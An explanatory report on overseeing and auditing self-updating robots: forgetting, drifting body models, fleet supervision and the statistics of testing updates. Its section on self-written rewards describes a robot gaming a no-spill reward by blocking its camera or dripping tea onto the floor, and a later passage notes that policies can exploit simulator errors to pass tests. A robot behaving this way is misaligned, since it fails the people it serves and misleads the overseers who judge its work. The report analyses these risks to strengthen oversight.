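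There is better evidence that physical robots can lose skills when they learn new ones. Training on a new task adjusts the same weights that store the old skills, and nothing in the new data preserves them. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught a VLA five tasks for a single robot arm, one after another. By the end, its average score across the five was 31.4 out of 100, compared with 86.9 for policies that had each learned one task. Its score on the second task had fallen to zero.

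*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. But Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier tests of this kind underestimated forgetting, because the simulated tasks resembled one another and the models might have seen them in training.

Zhu and colleagues also found that mixing old demonstrations into the new training was an effective remedy, raising the average score to 97.2. Keeping 2 per cent of the demonstrations prevented nearly all the forgetting, as long as the training used them often enough.

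Engineers had chosen to teach and test these useful skills. A protective skill, such as freezing when a hand comes under the spout, is easier to lose because the robot rarely needs it. If a hand appears once in 2,000 pours, a batch of 500 pours has about a 78 per cent chance of containing no example. Mixing in old recordings helps only if the relevant ones were kept, and an engineer who keeps a random 2 per cent will probably discard any particular recording. It would be safer to treat the protective skill as a separate task, with its own reserved recordings and test.

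Nguyen and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which no update may worsen a robot's results on a protected set of safety measures. They know of no humanoid robot that enforces such a rule. The protected set would need occasional revision, because a robot with a new gripper should forget the grip force it learned for the old one.

### A body model that no longer fits

Nguyen and colleagues add the body as a fifth route to Shao and colleagues' four. Wear can make the robot's model of its body wrong, although wear is not itself an update. The robot will then choose and test its updates using false information.

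Suppose the tea robot's wrist has worn so that its true angle differs by three degrees from the angle in the body model. If the spout is 30 centimetres from the wrist, the spout is

30 × sin 3° ≈ 1.6 centimetres

from where the robot's software places it. That could be enough to pour boiling water over the rim of a cup and onto the hand holding it. If the robot practises a faster pour in a simulator that uses the same body model, the simulated water will land in the cup every time. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a faulty body model can undermine every other safety mechanism in this way.

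The robot can also introduce the error itself. If someone overfills the kettle and the arm rises slowly, the robot may permanently add force, as if its motor had weakened. The next day it jerks a half-empty kettle into the air. It may also learn to compensate for the loose wrist, then pour to one side after a technician repairs the joint.

A robot's body would keep wearing out even if such updates were forbidden, so a ban would not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe a legged robot that learned a model of its own body from a single camera. It could detect a damaged part by comparing the model's predictions with what the camera showed, and then adjust its movements. Updating the body model can therefore make a robot safer, even though it also creates a risk.

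### Rewards that the robot writes for itself

Some systems write the score that they learn to maximise. In Eureka, a method described by Nguyen and colleagues, a language model writes reward functions as computer code, trains a simulated robot with each one and revises the code based on the results. These functions worked better than ones written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, so developers have a good reason to use such methods.

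The robot may also find a way to earn the reward without doing what anyone wanted. Suppose the tea robot spills some tea, and its language model responds by writing a reward that subtracts a point for every drop the camera sees on the counter. The robot can avoid losing points by pouring carefully, but also by blocking the camera with its arm or letting the tea drip onto the floor. Engineers write flawed rewards too, but then a person has at least decided what the robot should aim for, whereas perhaps nobody has read a reward the robot wrote for itself.

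The refund-granting software agent made a similar mistake when it concluded on its own that a good rating meant a job well done. For physical robots, the evidence so far is mainly that developers expect the problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that turns a model's explanation of a robot's failure into a new reward. Its designers also train the robot to imitate its own successful attempts, because the policy could otherwise exploit the reward. This keeps the robot tied to actual success at the task, but if success is defined only as a full cup, the robot can still spill water on the floor.

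## Who is able to check or correct an agent that keeps changing?

An overseer needs the power to see, judge, stop and reverse an update, but these powers usually belong to different people, who may also want different things. For example, the owner of the tea robot can see the water on her floor but can't change the reward that allowed the robot to spill it. That job falls to an engineer at the manufacturer who has never seen her kitchen.

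### What each person can see and do

This table describes a typical arrangement for a fleet, a group of robots that share experience and run copies of one policy.

| Overseer | What they see | How fast they can act | What they can change | What they may want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The robot's movements nearby | Seconds, if they can reach a stop button | Nothing in the software | Not to be hit, blocked or filmed |
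| User | What the robot does in one home | Seconds | Settings, and some of the examples the robot learns from | Help done her way, and privacy |
| On-site operator | Several robots at work | Seconds | Which robot stops, and what it practises next | A shift with few stoppages |
| Remote operator | Camera feeds, often only after a call for help | Seconds to minutes | What one robot does next | A short queue |
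| Fleet engineer | Pooled recordings, test scores, version history | Minutes to hours | Training, release and rollback for every robot | A higher success rate |
| Manufacturer | Complaints, accidents and costs across the fleet | Hours to days | Staffing, release rules, whether the robots run at all | Sales and a good reputation |
| Outside auditor | Documents, interviews, site visits | Months | Usually only its own verdict | Evidence that the company follows a standard |

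People close to the robot can act within seconds, but only on one or a few robots. The people who can change every robot act later and rely on recordings and averages.

Bystanders have the least power, and they may not know who runs the robot or that it learns. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a child visiting the tea robot's owner gets no such training.

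Operators who supervise robots also influence what the robots learn. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve real robots. A floor operator walked among the robots, put the objects back after each attempt, and used a portable keyboard to call for a takeover. A teleoperator stayed in one place and used virtual-reality controls to steer whichever robot needed help. Learning to teleoperate well often takes weeks or months. For example, the teleoperator has to slow down when inserting a test tube, because the policy will learn to do the same.

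The floor operator deliberately arranged the objects in ways that often made the policy fail, and so decided what the robots practised. The times when she called for a takeover also served as training data for a model that predicts when a robot needs help. If she never notices that a robot is scraping the table, the model probably won't learn to call for help when that happens.

Neither operator approves updates. When the system learns continuously, its server starts training as soon as enough new data arrives, then sends the new policy to the computers that control the robots.

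Remote staff for driverless cars often have less control than HELP's teleoperator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's remote agents answer specific questions from a car, which can use or reject their advice, and do not continuously monitor the cars. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Engineers start the updates that Waymo describes, so its cars are not self-evolving in the sense used here. They still show how remote staffing works in a much larger fleet than those of the learning robots studied so far.

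*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that practice varies among seven driverless-vehicle companies. Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Being able to reject advice protects a car from an operator's mistake only if its software recognises the mistake, and the software may also reject good advice.

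In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026) argues that people should judge a self-driving car and its remote assistant together, by whether the combination is acceptably safe. For a robot that learns, this means that an update can make it more dangerous by changing when it asks for help, even if it moves exactly as before.

Outside auditors work much more slowly. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and the process it uses to argue that its cars are safe. Over several months, the auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and spent several days observing remote operations. Such an audit can show whether a company follows a sound procedure, but it does not test each new version of the software.

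### Updates that arrive in under a minute

Some learning robots receive new policies far too often for an audit of that kind. In Learning While Deploying, which Wang and colleagues ran on 16 robots, the central computer sends out a new policy every 50 training steps. In an eight-hour run, the median time for a published policy to reach a robot was 38 seconds, and 99 per cent arrived within 55 seconds. The robots load the new policy between attempts at a task, so a robot halfway through making tea finishes with the old one.

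Recordings reached the central computer almost as quickly, and it could train on them a median of 41 seconds after a robot produced them. An operator's correction could therefore start to influence the other 15 robots within minutes, though one correction among so many recordings would rarely have a visible effect.

The published procedure does not include a step at which a person approves a version. People could instead review what the robots do, but this takes a lot of labour. The main experiment collected about 60 robot-hours of experience in four hours. Watching all of it in real time would take

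60 ÷ 4 = 15 people,

or almost one per robot, with no breaks. In the eight-hour run, the fleet finished 1,604 attempts, which is one every 18 seconds. A lone reviewer would have to watch the recordings at about 16 times normal speed to keep up.

A commercial fleet would need far more reviewers. If 10,000 household robots each worked two hours a day, reviewing all their activity would take 2,500 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a random 1 per cent sample would take only 25 people, but if the fleet made one dangerous movement a day, they would have a 1 in 100 chance of seeing it.

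Even 15 perfectly attentive people would see only what the robots had already done, and not what the newest policy would do if a child ran into the kitchen. To catch the scalding spills in the earlier example, they would need to watch about 600 pours. The fleet makes about 200 attempts an hour, so this would take about three hours even if every attempt were a pour. If the computer published a new policy every five minutes, it would publish about 36 more versions in that time.

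Robots can learn from a fleet without such frequent releases. RECAP's engineers retrain in batches, which gives them time to test each version, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their real-time schedule may not be best for larger deployments. During the wait, the robots keep making a mistake that the next version would fix. If the mistake is spilling a drink, a day's delay for a proper test is reasonable. If the current version is scalding people, it would be better to stop the robots than to rush out a new policy.

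### How many robots can one person supervise?

Researchers estimate how many drones one person can control with a measure called fan-out. As *FleetScape* (2026) explains, it uses two quantities: activity time, which is roughly how long a drone can keep working after someone attends to it, and interaction time, which is how long that attention takes. In its simplest form,

fan-out ≈ activity time ÷ interaction time.

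*Reverse to Advance* (2026) allows a similar estimate for robot arms. An arm learning to handle test tubes needed 42 seconds of human help during 1,365 seconds of work, so one person could in theory serve about 32 such arms. The paper estimates that a person overseeing ten arms would be busy 31 per cent of the time on this task and 8.5 per cent on the least demanding one. These are projections from a single robot, and the paper warns that they give no upper limit on how many robots might request help at once.

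If the ten arms needed help independently, two or more would need it at once only about 4 per cent of the time. But robots that run the same policy share its faults. If an update makes every arm drop a certain kind of tube, they may all call for help around the time those tubes arrive.

In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo says that a spike in requests created a backlog and that late replies added to congestion in some cases. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question that takes 30 seconds to answer. Even if all 70 agents work only on these questions, the last car waits about seven minutes.

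Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted in a commentary that some of the cars also blocked one another. Someone may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car's request separately.

Waymo paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over. It then began updating the whole fleet with more information about power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update may well be safer than leaving cars stuck in traffic, but it also shows that the manufacturer decides how often a car consults a person, and can respond to overworked supervisors by making the cars rely on them less.

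The number of robots per person depends heavily on what the person has to do.

| Setting | Robots per person | The person's job |
|---|---|---|
| Small civil drones in the US, without a waiver | 1 | Controls the drone directly |
| HELP | 6 | One person watches and resets, another takes over |
| Waymo | About 43 | Answers when a car asks |
| Field studies by the US defence research agency DARPA | 100 | Supervises the whole group |

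*GURU* (2026) reports that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, the DARPA figure, but that the measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload. A ratio of robots to supervisors that works on a quiet day can therefore be too high when supervision matters most. None of these figures includes time to judge updates, which is a separate job.

### Inattention, delay and bad corrections

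People can miss things even when they watch only two robots. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) had participants watch recordings of two robots from six camera views while software tracked the participants' eyes. Participants then explained why they had switched from one view to another. Some patterns were common to several people, but others varied by person and scene.

The researchers hope designers will eventually adjust robots' behaviour to suit each operator's attention, so that a robot folding towels doesn't distract her from one carrying something hot. They imagine measuring her attention once, before deployment. That would be a problem for a robot that keeps learning, because an update could change the movements that used to draw her attention.

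A robot that is usually right can still make many mistakes for its supervisor to catch. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements a day. Twelve such robots would make 1,200, or one every 72 seconds around the clock. Most would be harmless, so the supervisor would have to pick out the dangerous ones.

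Remote supervisors also see events late. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that average one-way network delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 10 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in that time, before the operator has begun to react. A HELP robot goes into standby while it waits for the teleoperator. Standby works well at a laboratory bench, but less well when the robot is holding a full kettle over someone's hand.

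When people step in to correct a robot, they may teach it something unhelpful. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a method that learned by imitating human corrections improved little on the long tasks and got worse at brewing tea, its average score falling from 0.64 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that the corrections varied too much for the policy to learn from them consistently.

Software can determine when to call a person, but it may call at the wrong time. In a driving simulator example from Xue and colleagues, a model trained to imitate people's interventions called for help at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards. Another model, which called for help when the driving software was uncertain, was unlikely to call when the car was pointing in a dangerous direction. After a few visits to a dangerous place, the software can become less uncertain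 there without becoming safer.

### One correction can change robots in other homes

If household robots pooled their experience, as in Learning While Deploying, one person's correction would also affect how robots behave in other people's homes. None of the studies discussed here has tested this in customers' homes, but the problem follows from pooling experience.

Suppose robots in two homes share a policy. One owner teaches her robot to leave the kitchen door open for the cat, but in the other home the door has to stay shut because a toddler might reach the kettle. The policy can behave differently in the two homes only if it receives information that distinguishes them, and the two kitchens may look alike when the toddler is asleep upstairs. The second family's robot could then start leaving the door open although nobody there taught it to.

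The family can close the door and correct their robot, but they can't refuse the update if the robot installs it automatically. They also can't inspect the correction behind the update. The manufacturer has a good reason to withhold it, since it is a recording of somebody else's kitchen, and the family would learn nothing from a list of changed network weights.

The cat's owner does not have much control over her own robot either. If she contributes 20 corrections to a store of 20,000 equally weighted recordings, they make up 0.1 per cent of the training data. Her corrections can slightly affect thousands of robots, but if most households close the door, her own robot may go back to closing it.

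The argument for sharing is still strong. If a robot scalds someone because it misjudged a new kind of cup, every other robot should learn to avoid the same accident without causing it first. The manufacturer is also the only party that can compare thousands of homes and notice a problem that looks like bad luck in each of them.

A manufacturer that judges updates by their average effect can overlook the households they harm. Suppose an update prevents 100 spills a year across 10,000 homes but causes 20 more in the 200 homes with toddlers. The total falls by 80, so the engineer sees an improvement, even though the families with toddlers are worse off.

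### Dividing the authority

One way to divide authority is to let anyone near a robot stop it, while only the manufacturer can release updates. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a draft review about software agents, supports a similar separation between what an agent can learn and what it has permission to do. An agent could practise a new skill in a test environment, but it would need outside permission to use the skill elsewhere and could never grant itself wider permissions. A record that the agent cannot edit would show the evidence for each change, the test results, who authorised it and which version to restore if it goes wrong.

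This is a sensible starting point, because stopping a robot has to be quick and local, while testing a shared policy takes data and equipment that no household has. But a local stop halts only one robot, and if the fault is in the shared policy, the other 9,999 still have it.

The manufacturer could count how often people stop its robots and suspend an update when there are too many stops, but people also stop robots for harmless reasons. If each of 10,000 robots is stopped once a month for a harmless reason, the fleet has about 333 such stops a day. If an update then caused 20 dangerous incidents a day, each ending in a stop, the increase would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. The count is more useful if people can say why they stopped the robot, even just by choosing "danger" or "not now". A report of danger should reach, at any hour, an engineer who can suspend the update. Otherwise,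 a fault that appears on Friday night may stay in the fleet until Monday.

Owners could also have the right to refuse an update and keep the previous version. This would have helped the family with the toddler, but only if they had known what the update would do. Refusing can be dangerous if the same update also fixes a fault in how the robot grips a kettle. The manufacturer would also have to test and repair every version that owners keep.

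The robot could instead store personal corrections in a small network separate from the shared policy, like the one in RL Token, and the owner could delete that network if she didn't like the result. The cat's owner could then have her door open without affecting anyone else. But the manufacturer could not easily test thousands of different household networks. An old network might also work badly with a new shared policy, because it learned to refine the previous policy's movements.

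Authority could also depend on what an update changes, with owners deciding matters of taste and the manufacturer deciding matters of safety. This works for how much the robot talks, but less well for what it does with the kitchen door, which is a matter of taste in one home and of safety in another. Owners would at least need a way to tell the manufacturer about such differences. Bystanders, such as a visiting child, can't change the robot's settings, so they would need someone to represent them.

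Under all these arrangements, the manufacturer judges updates from which it also profits. Outsiders currently have little information to check its judgement. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, all seven refused to say, so outsiders could not tell whether an update had made the vehicles more or less dependent on people.

An outside auditor with access to those figures still couldn't review a new policy every few minutes, and any software used to review them would itself need checking. The auditor could instead examine the company's rules for releasing updates, then compare a random sample of releases with the records. To act as an overseer, the auditor would also need the power to suspend automatic releases when the company breaks those rules.

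## Why is it hard to audit an update to a physical robot?

An outside auditor who samples a company's releases still has to establish what each one changed in the robot, why it changed, and how the change affects the robot's behaviour. Suppose the tea robot's owner complains that it has started pouring from higher up. The auditor would want to know which part of the software differs from last week's version, which experience led to the difference, and whether the robot now scalds people more often. Engineers can usually find the files that differ. Tracing the change to its cause is harder, and measuring its effect can take hundreds of hours of physical testing.

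### What an auditor can read

How much a person can learn by reading an update depends on where the robot stores it. A robot can store a change in code, memory, the policy's weights, a prompt, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that adjusts what a frozen network does. A prompt can be ordinary text or a latent prompt, a short list of numbers that steers a network but does not correspond to words.

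| What changes | Can a person read it? | How can a person test it? | How can a person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, such as a skill or a reward | Yes, including the exact lines that differ | Run the code by itself, then on the robot | Restore the old file |
| Written prompt or lesson | Yes | Run the same tasks with and without it | Delete the text |
| Latent prompt | No | Swap the old and new prompts | Restore the old numbers |
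| Memory | Yes for notes and recordings, no for internal network values | Run the same tasks with the memory emptied | Delete the entry and anything the robot derived from it |
| Adapter | No | Switch it on and off | Remove it |
| Weights of the whole policy | No | Compare the complete old and new policies | Restore a saved copy |

A person who can read an update may still be unable to predict its effects. The lesson to avoid unnecessary distractions, used with simulated household agents, looks harmless. With reward code, a person can read what the robot is meant to maximise, but training on that reward changes weights that nobody can read.

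Undoing an update also gets harder as later ones build on it. If a fault entered the policy's weights ten updates ago, restoring the version from before the fault also discards the nine later updates, some of which may have fixed other problems. Deleting a skill can break a newer skill that calls it.

Nguyen and colleagues see a trend towards putting changes made after deployment into small modules that people can reverse. This helps auditors, but some of the best results on real robots, including those of RECAP and Learning While Deploying, come from retraining the policy's own weights.

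### Looking inside the network

Researchers can still learn something about unreadable weights by studying a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between receiving a camera image and producing a movement. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the activations of a vision-language-action model (VLA) while it did one task. They then inserted those activations into the same VLA while it was given a different scene and instruction. If the activations represented something like "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for a cup in the new scene. If they represented a path through space, it should have repeated the old movement.

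In simulation, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), mostly repeated the old movement, following the inserted task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two of the other VLAs, at 52 and 57 per cent.

A real arm running π0.5 could also be redirected by inserting activations from another task. When told to put a soft toy in a bowl, it stacked blocks instead in all 26 trials. With the tasks reversed, it followed the inserted activations in 18 of 26. Random activations of the same strength redirected it only once in 48 trials. When the object was moved by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on empty air. This helps explain why a policy can fail when someone moves a basket slightly. An auditor could not have learned the reason just by watching the failures.

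Information inside a network may have little influence on what the robot does. A simple classifier could identify from the VLAs' activations what kind of instruction they had received, with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. An auditor who found that the tea robot's policy detects a hand under the spout would still have to check that the arm stops when a hand is there.

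Grant and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts. They found 79 concepts to do with motion, objects and space, but removing a single feature changed nothing in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the VLA. An auditor who noticed that an update had altered one feature could not tell from that alone whether the robot would behave differently.

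These methods are useful for testing a suspicion about a particular failure, but they do not list everything an update changed, so someone still has to run the robot to find out what the update does. Grant and colleagues' physical experiments also covered only one VLA and one pair of tasks.

### The cost of testing

Suppose an auditor wants to show that the updated tea robot fails dangerously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of getting through n attempts without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs so many attempts that a robot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing them all safely:

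0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000.

If each trial lasts four minutes, about as long as Wang and colleagues' long tasks, 3,000 trials take 200 robot-hours, or 12.5 hours on their 16 robots. Those 200 robot-hours are more than three times the roughly 60 that the fleet spent learning.

The robot has to succeed in all 3,000 trials. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,740. The test can also reject good updates, because a robot that fails only once in 2,000 attempts has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

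A robot that keeps proposing updates can also have one pass by luck. If the auditor tests 20 versions that each fail once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. An auditor who sees only the version that passed would be too confident in it.

It takes fewer trials to notice a large drop in ordinary performance. Suppose the old version succeeds in 95 per cent of attempts and the new one in 90 per cent. A standard formula for the number of trials per version is

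n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Here n is about 430, so testing both versions takes 57 robot-hours, almost as long as the fleet spent learning. Even then, the auditor would miss one such drop in five. Detecting a fall from 95 to 94 per cent would take about 8,100 trials per version.

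Robotics researchers typically run only 20 to 40 trials to evaluate a policy, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true success rate of only 83.2 per cent, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites an example in which one policy beats another by 18 percentage points over 20 trials each, but the chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually better is still more than one in ten.

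Testers can save some work by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the answer is clear. This needs a statistical test designed for repeated checking, because stopping an ordinary test when the results look clear makes false conclusions more likely. *Physical AI* describes one such test that cut the number of trials by up to 32 per cent. Even with that saving, the example of 3,000 trials would take more than a hundred robot-hours.

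### What the numbers assume

These calculations rest on four assumptions that are doubtful for physical robots: the trials are independent, the robot's chance of failure stays the same, the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the robot, and someone notices every failure.

Testers can restart a program in exactly the same state, but after a robot pours from a kettle, someone has to empty the cup, refill the kettle and put everything back. At one minute per reset, 3,000 trials need 50 hours of resetting. Without resets, a mistake in one trial can affect later ones. If the robot leaves a puddle, for example, the next cup may slip. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots that do one job after another without resets, notes that treating such jobs as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. It recommends either counting each whole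 run as one result or accounting for the links between jobs within a run.

Trials can also be related because they use the same objects. Suppose the tea robot pours safely 300 times into each of 10 kinds of cup. That makes 3,000 trials, but if its failures depend mainly on the shape of the cup, the auditor has effectively tested only 10 cases, and up to 26 per cent of all kinds of cup could still cause failures. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting objects rather than attempts when the claim is that a robot can handle objects it has not seen before.

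Testing also wears the robot out. By the last of 3,000 trials, its gripper pads may be smoother and its wrist looser than at the start. If the team tests the old version first and the new version afterwards, it may blame the update for differences caused by wear or a change in lighting. Running the trials of both versions in random order helps with the comparison, but a robot fresh from the test laboratory still will not behave like one that has spent three years in a steamy kitchen.

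A team also cannot test the robot in every kind of kitchen. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera position, instruction wording, the starting positions of objects and table height among the factors that vary. Five options for each of these four would give 625 combinations, and 3,000 trials would cover each one fewer than five times on average. The paper proposes choosing each new trial according to what the earlier ones left most uncertain. This makes better use of the trials, but it relies on a statistical model to predict the results for combinations that nobody tried.

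Some dangerous situations are so rare that ordinary trials seldom include them. Suppose a hand comes under the spout once in 2,000 pours, and an update makes the robot ignore the hand one time in ten, so that it scalds someone once in 20,000 pours. An auditor would need about 60,000 random pours to show that the rate is lower than this. If the auditor instead puts a dummy hand under the spout every time, 29 trials without a failure are enough to show that the robot ignores it less than one time in ten. Staged tests therefore need far fewer trials, but they work only if someone has thought of the danger and the robot treats the dummy as it would a real hand.

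The auditor can't test the update on a real person's hand, because restoring the old policy would not heal a burn. Releasing the update to a few homes first would limit how many people it could hurt, but those people would still be test subjects. The auditor may also miss delayed harm, such as a weakened cup handle that comes off a week later.

### Testing in simulation

Simulated robots need no resets, do not wear out, and cannot hurt anyone. They can run in a physics simulator, which uses equations and detailed 3D models to calculate how objects move, or in a world model, which predicts what the robot's cameras would show. Either is useful as evidence in an audit only to the extent that its results match those of real robots.

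Physics simulators and world models can both be good at ranking policies. In *X2Real* (2026), the company X Square Robot adjusted a physics simulator until its simulated arms, following recorded movements, stayed within millimetres of the real arms. Simulated and real scores then had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 means they lie on a straight line. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks. The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 situations.

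The highest figure comes from a test in which the world model received the first camera image and the policy's sequence of movements, and predicted what those movements would lead to. GPT-5 then judged from the generated video whether the robot had succeeded. This shows that the model can predict the results of given movements, but to test an update that has never run on a robot, it would also have to generate images realistic enough for the policy to choose the same movements as it would in a real kitchen.

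Simulated scores can also correlate highly with real ones when they are all 20 points too high. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), a world model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The study checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) instead found slightly higher scores in its simulator than in reality. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks look too easy, though this comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy. An auditor therefore can't correct for the error by always adding or subtracting the same margin.

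A predicted success rate can be nearly right even when many of the individual predictions are wrong. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared an existing world model, Ctrl-World, with a physics simulator over 240 attempts. Ctrl-World overestimated the success rate by only 5.4 percentage points, because its errors partly cancelled out. It predicted success in 26 attempts that failed, and the published figures imply that it predicted failure in 13 that succeeded. About a quarter of its predicted successes were therefore failures. An auditor relying on these predictions would not know to check those attempts, even if the robot had poured water over someone's hand in one of them.

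World models seem more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out. Choromanski and colleagues edited images of ordinary scenes to add hazards, then used the world model to predict what the robot would do. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop that had a pair of scissors inside when told to close it. The team repeated both scenes with real robots and props, and saw the same unsafe behaviour. A company could search thousands of simulated scenes this way and use its limited time on real robots to check the worst ones.

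Finding no dangers in such a search would be weaker evidence. The simulated episodes lasted eight seconds, whereas brewing tea takes minutes. The world model also simulated contact between small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere, so the model could miss real dangers as well as show false ones.

Badithela and colleagues offer a way to use simulation without trusting it completely. They run many simulated trials, repeat some of them on a real robot, and use the differences to correct the simulated average:

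estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) in the repeated trials.

Suppose the tea robot succeeds in 96 per cent of 1,000 simulated pours. The team repeats 50 of them on the real robot, and its success rate is 6 points lower than in the simulations of the same pours. The estimated real success rate is then 90 per cent, with a margin of error that accounts for both sets of trials. In experiments, this method saved 20 to 25 per cent of the real trials, but it saved none when the simulator was too inaccurate. At best, a saving of this size would reduce the 200 robot-hours to about 150.

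A self-evolving robot is also harder to audit if it practises in the same simulator that the auditor uses to test it. Its policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which raises its score even if the robot gets no better at real tasks such as making tea. Partly for this reason, X Square Robot keeps its training scenes separate from its test scenes. The best policy's success rate fell from 53.9 to 34.3 per cent in unfamiliar conditions, which tests in familiar conditions alone would not have revealed.

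### What a record would contain

Tests can show what an update does, but finding out why it happened requires a record. Nguyen and colleagues ask for a record of what changed and how the change affected the system. For the tea robot, a useful record would contain at least:

- the exact version of each part before and after the update, and the settings of the learning procedure
- the recordings, corrections and rewards behind the update, and the event that started it
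- every test result, including those of versions that failed
- the state of the robot's body at the time, such as its calibration, repairs and worn parts
- the robots that ran the update, the dates when they did so, and any stops or accidents

With such a record, an auditor could test an explanation. If she suspected that one household's corrections had taught the robot to pour from too high, she could retrain the policy without them and see whether the habit disappeared. The notes on the robot's body would help her check whether a loose wrist was the cause instead. Because retraining results can vary by chance, she might have to retrain several times and test each version, which would take a lot of work even with the record.

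The recordings needed to audit a household robot would also capture much of a family's private life. Wang and colleagues' robots each have three cameras. A household robot with the same equipment, working two hours a day, would record almost 2,200 hours of video a year. The footage needed to explain a change in how it pours might also show a child in pyjamas or a letter from the hospital. Feng and colleagues name the privacy of stored interaction histories as one of the main obstacles to robots that update their own memories.

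Whatever records the law requires, a manufacturer can protect the privacy of the people its robots record only by giving up some evidence. If it deletes the recordings after a month, nobody can trace a fault that takes two months to show. If it keeps only the seconds before someone presses the stop button, it loses the dangerous moments that nobody noticed. Blurring faces protects people's identities, but a robot that learns from frowns needs to see faces, and so does anyone checking what it learned.

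Alternatively, the robot could keep its recordings and send the manufacturer only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would reveal any later alteration. The owner could then release a recording after an accident, and the auditor could confirm that it was genuine. This would suit a robot that learns alone, but a fleet that pools its recordings has to upload them anyway.

### Measuring a robot over many updates

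An audit of one update can also miss a gradual decline. A robot that loses half a percentage point of reliability with each update will have lost ten points after 20 updates, but a test of practical size would not detect any single loss. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose evaluating the whole course of a robot's development, using four measures.

**Adaptation rate** measures how quickly the robot recovers after something changes, such as its gripper or its kitchen. If Δ is the number of update steps it needs to get back to nearly its old performance, the adaptation rate is

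η = 1/Δ.

**Transient cost** is the performance lost along the way. If u₀ is the average performance before the change and u(δ) is the performance δ steps after it, then

A = Σ [u₀ − u(δ)], added up from δ = 0 to Δ.

**Forgetting rate** compares the robot's current ability at each skill it once mastered, aₖ, with its best past ability at that skill. For K skills,

φ = (1/K) Σₖ (best past aₖ − current aₖ).

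**Safety-regression rate** is the share of update steps at which the robot is outside its permitted limits:

σ = (number of steps outside the limits) / (total number of steps).

Suppose the tea robot succeeds in 90 per cent of its tasks until a technician fits a new gripper. Its success rate drops to 60 per cent, then rises to 75 after one update and 86 after two. If "nearly its old performance" means at least 95 per cent of the old rate, or 85.5 per cent, the robot has recovered in two steps. Its adaptation rate is 1/2, and its transient cost is 30 + 15 + 4 = 49 percentage points. If it broke a protected limit at 2 of its last 50 update steps, its safety-regression rate is 0.04.

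The forgetting rate is an average across skills, so it can obscure the loss that matters most. If a robot with 20 skills completely loses the ability to stop for a hand while the other 19 stay at their best, the average loss is only 5 points. An auditor would need to see the result for each protective skill separately. The safety-regression rate also doesn't account for severity, because a spill on the counter and a scalded child each count as one violation if they happen at different steps.

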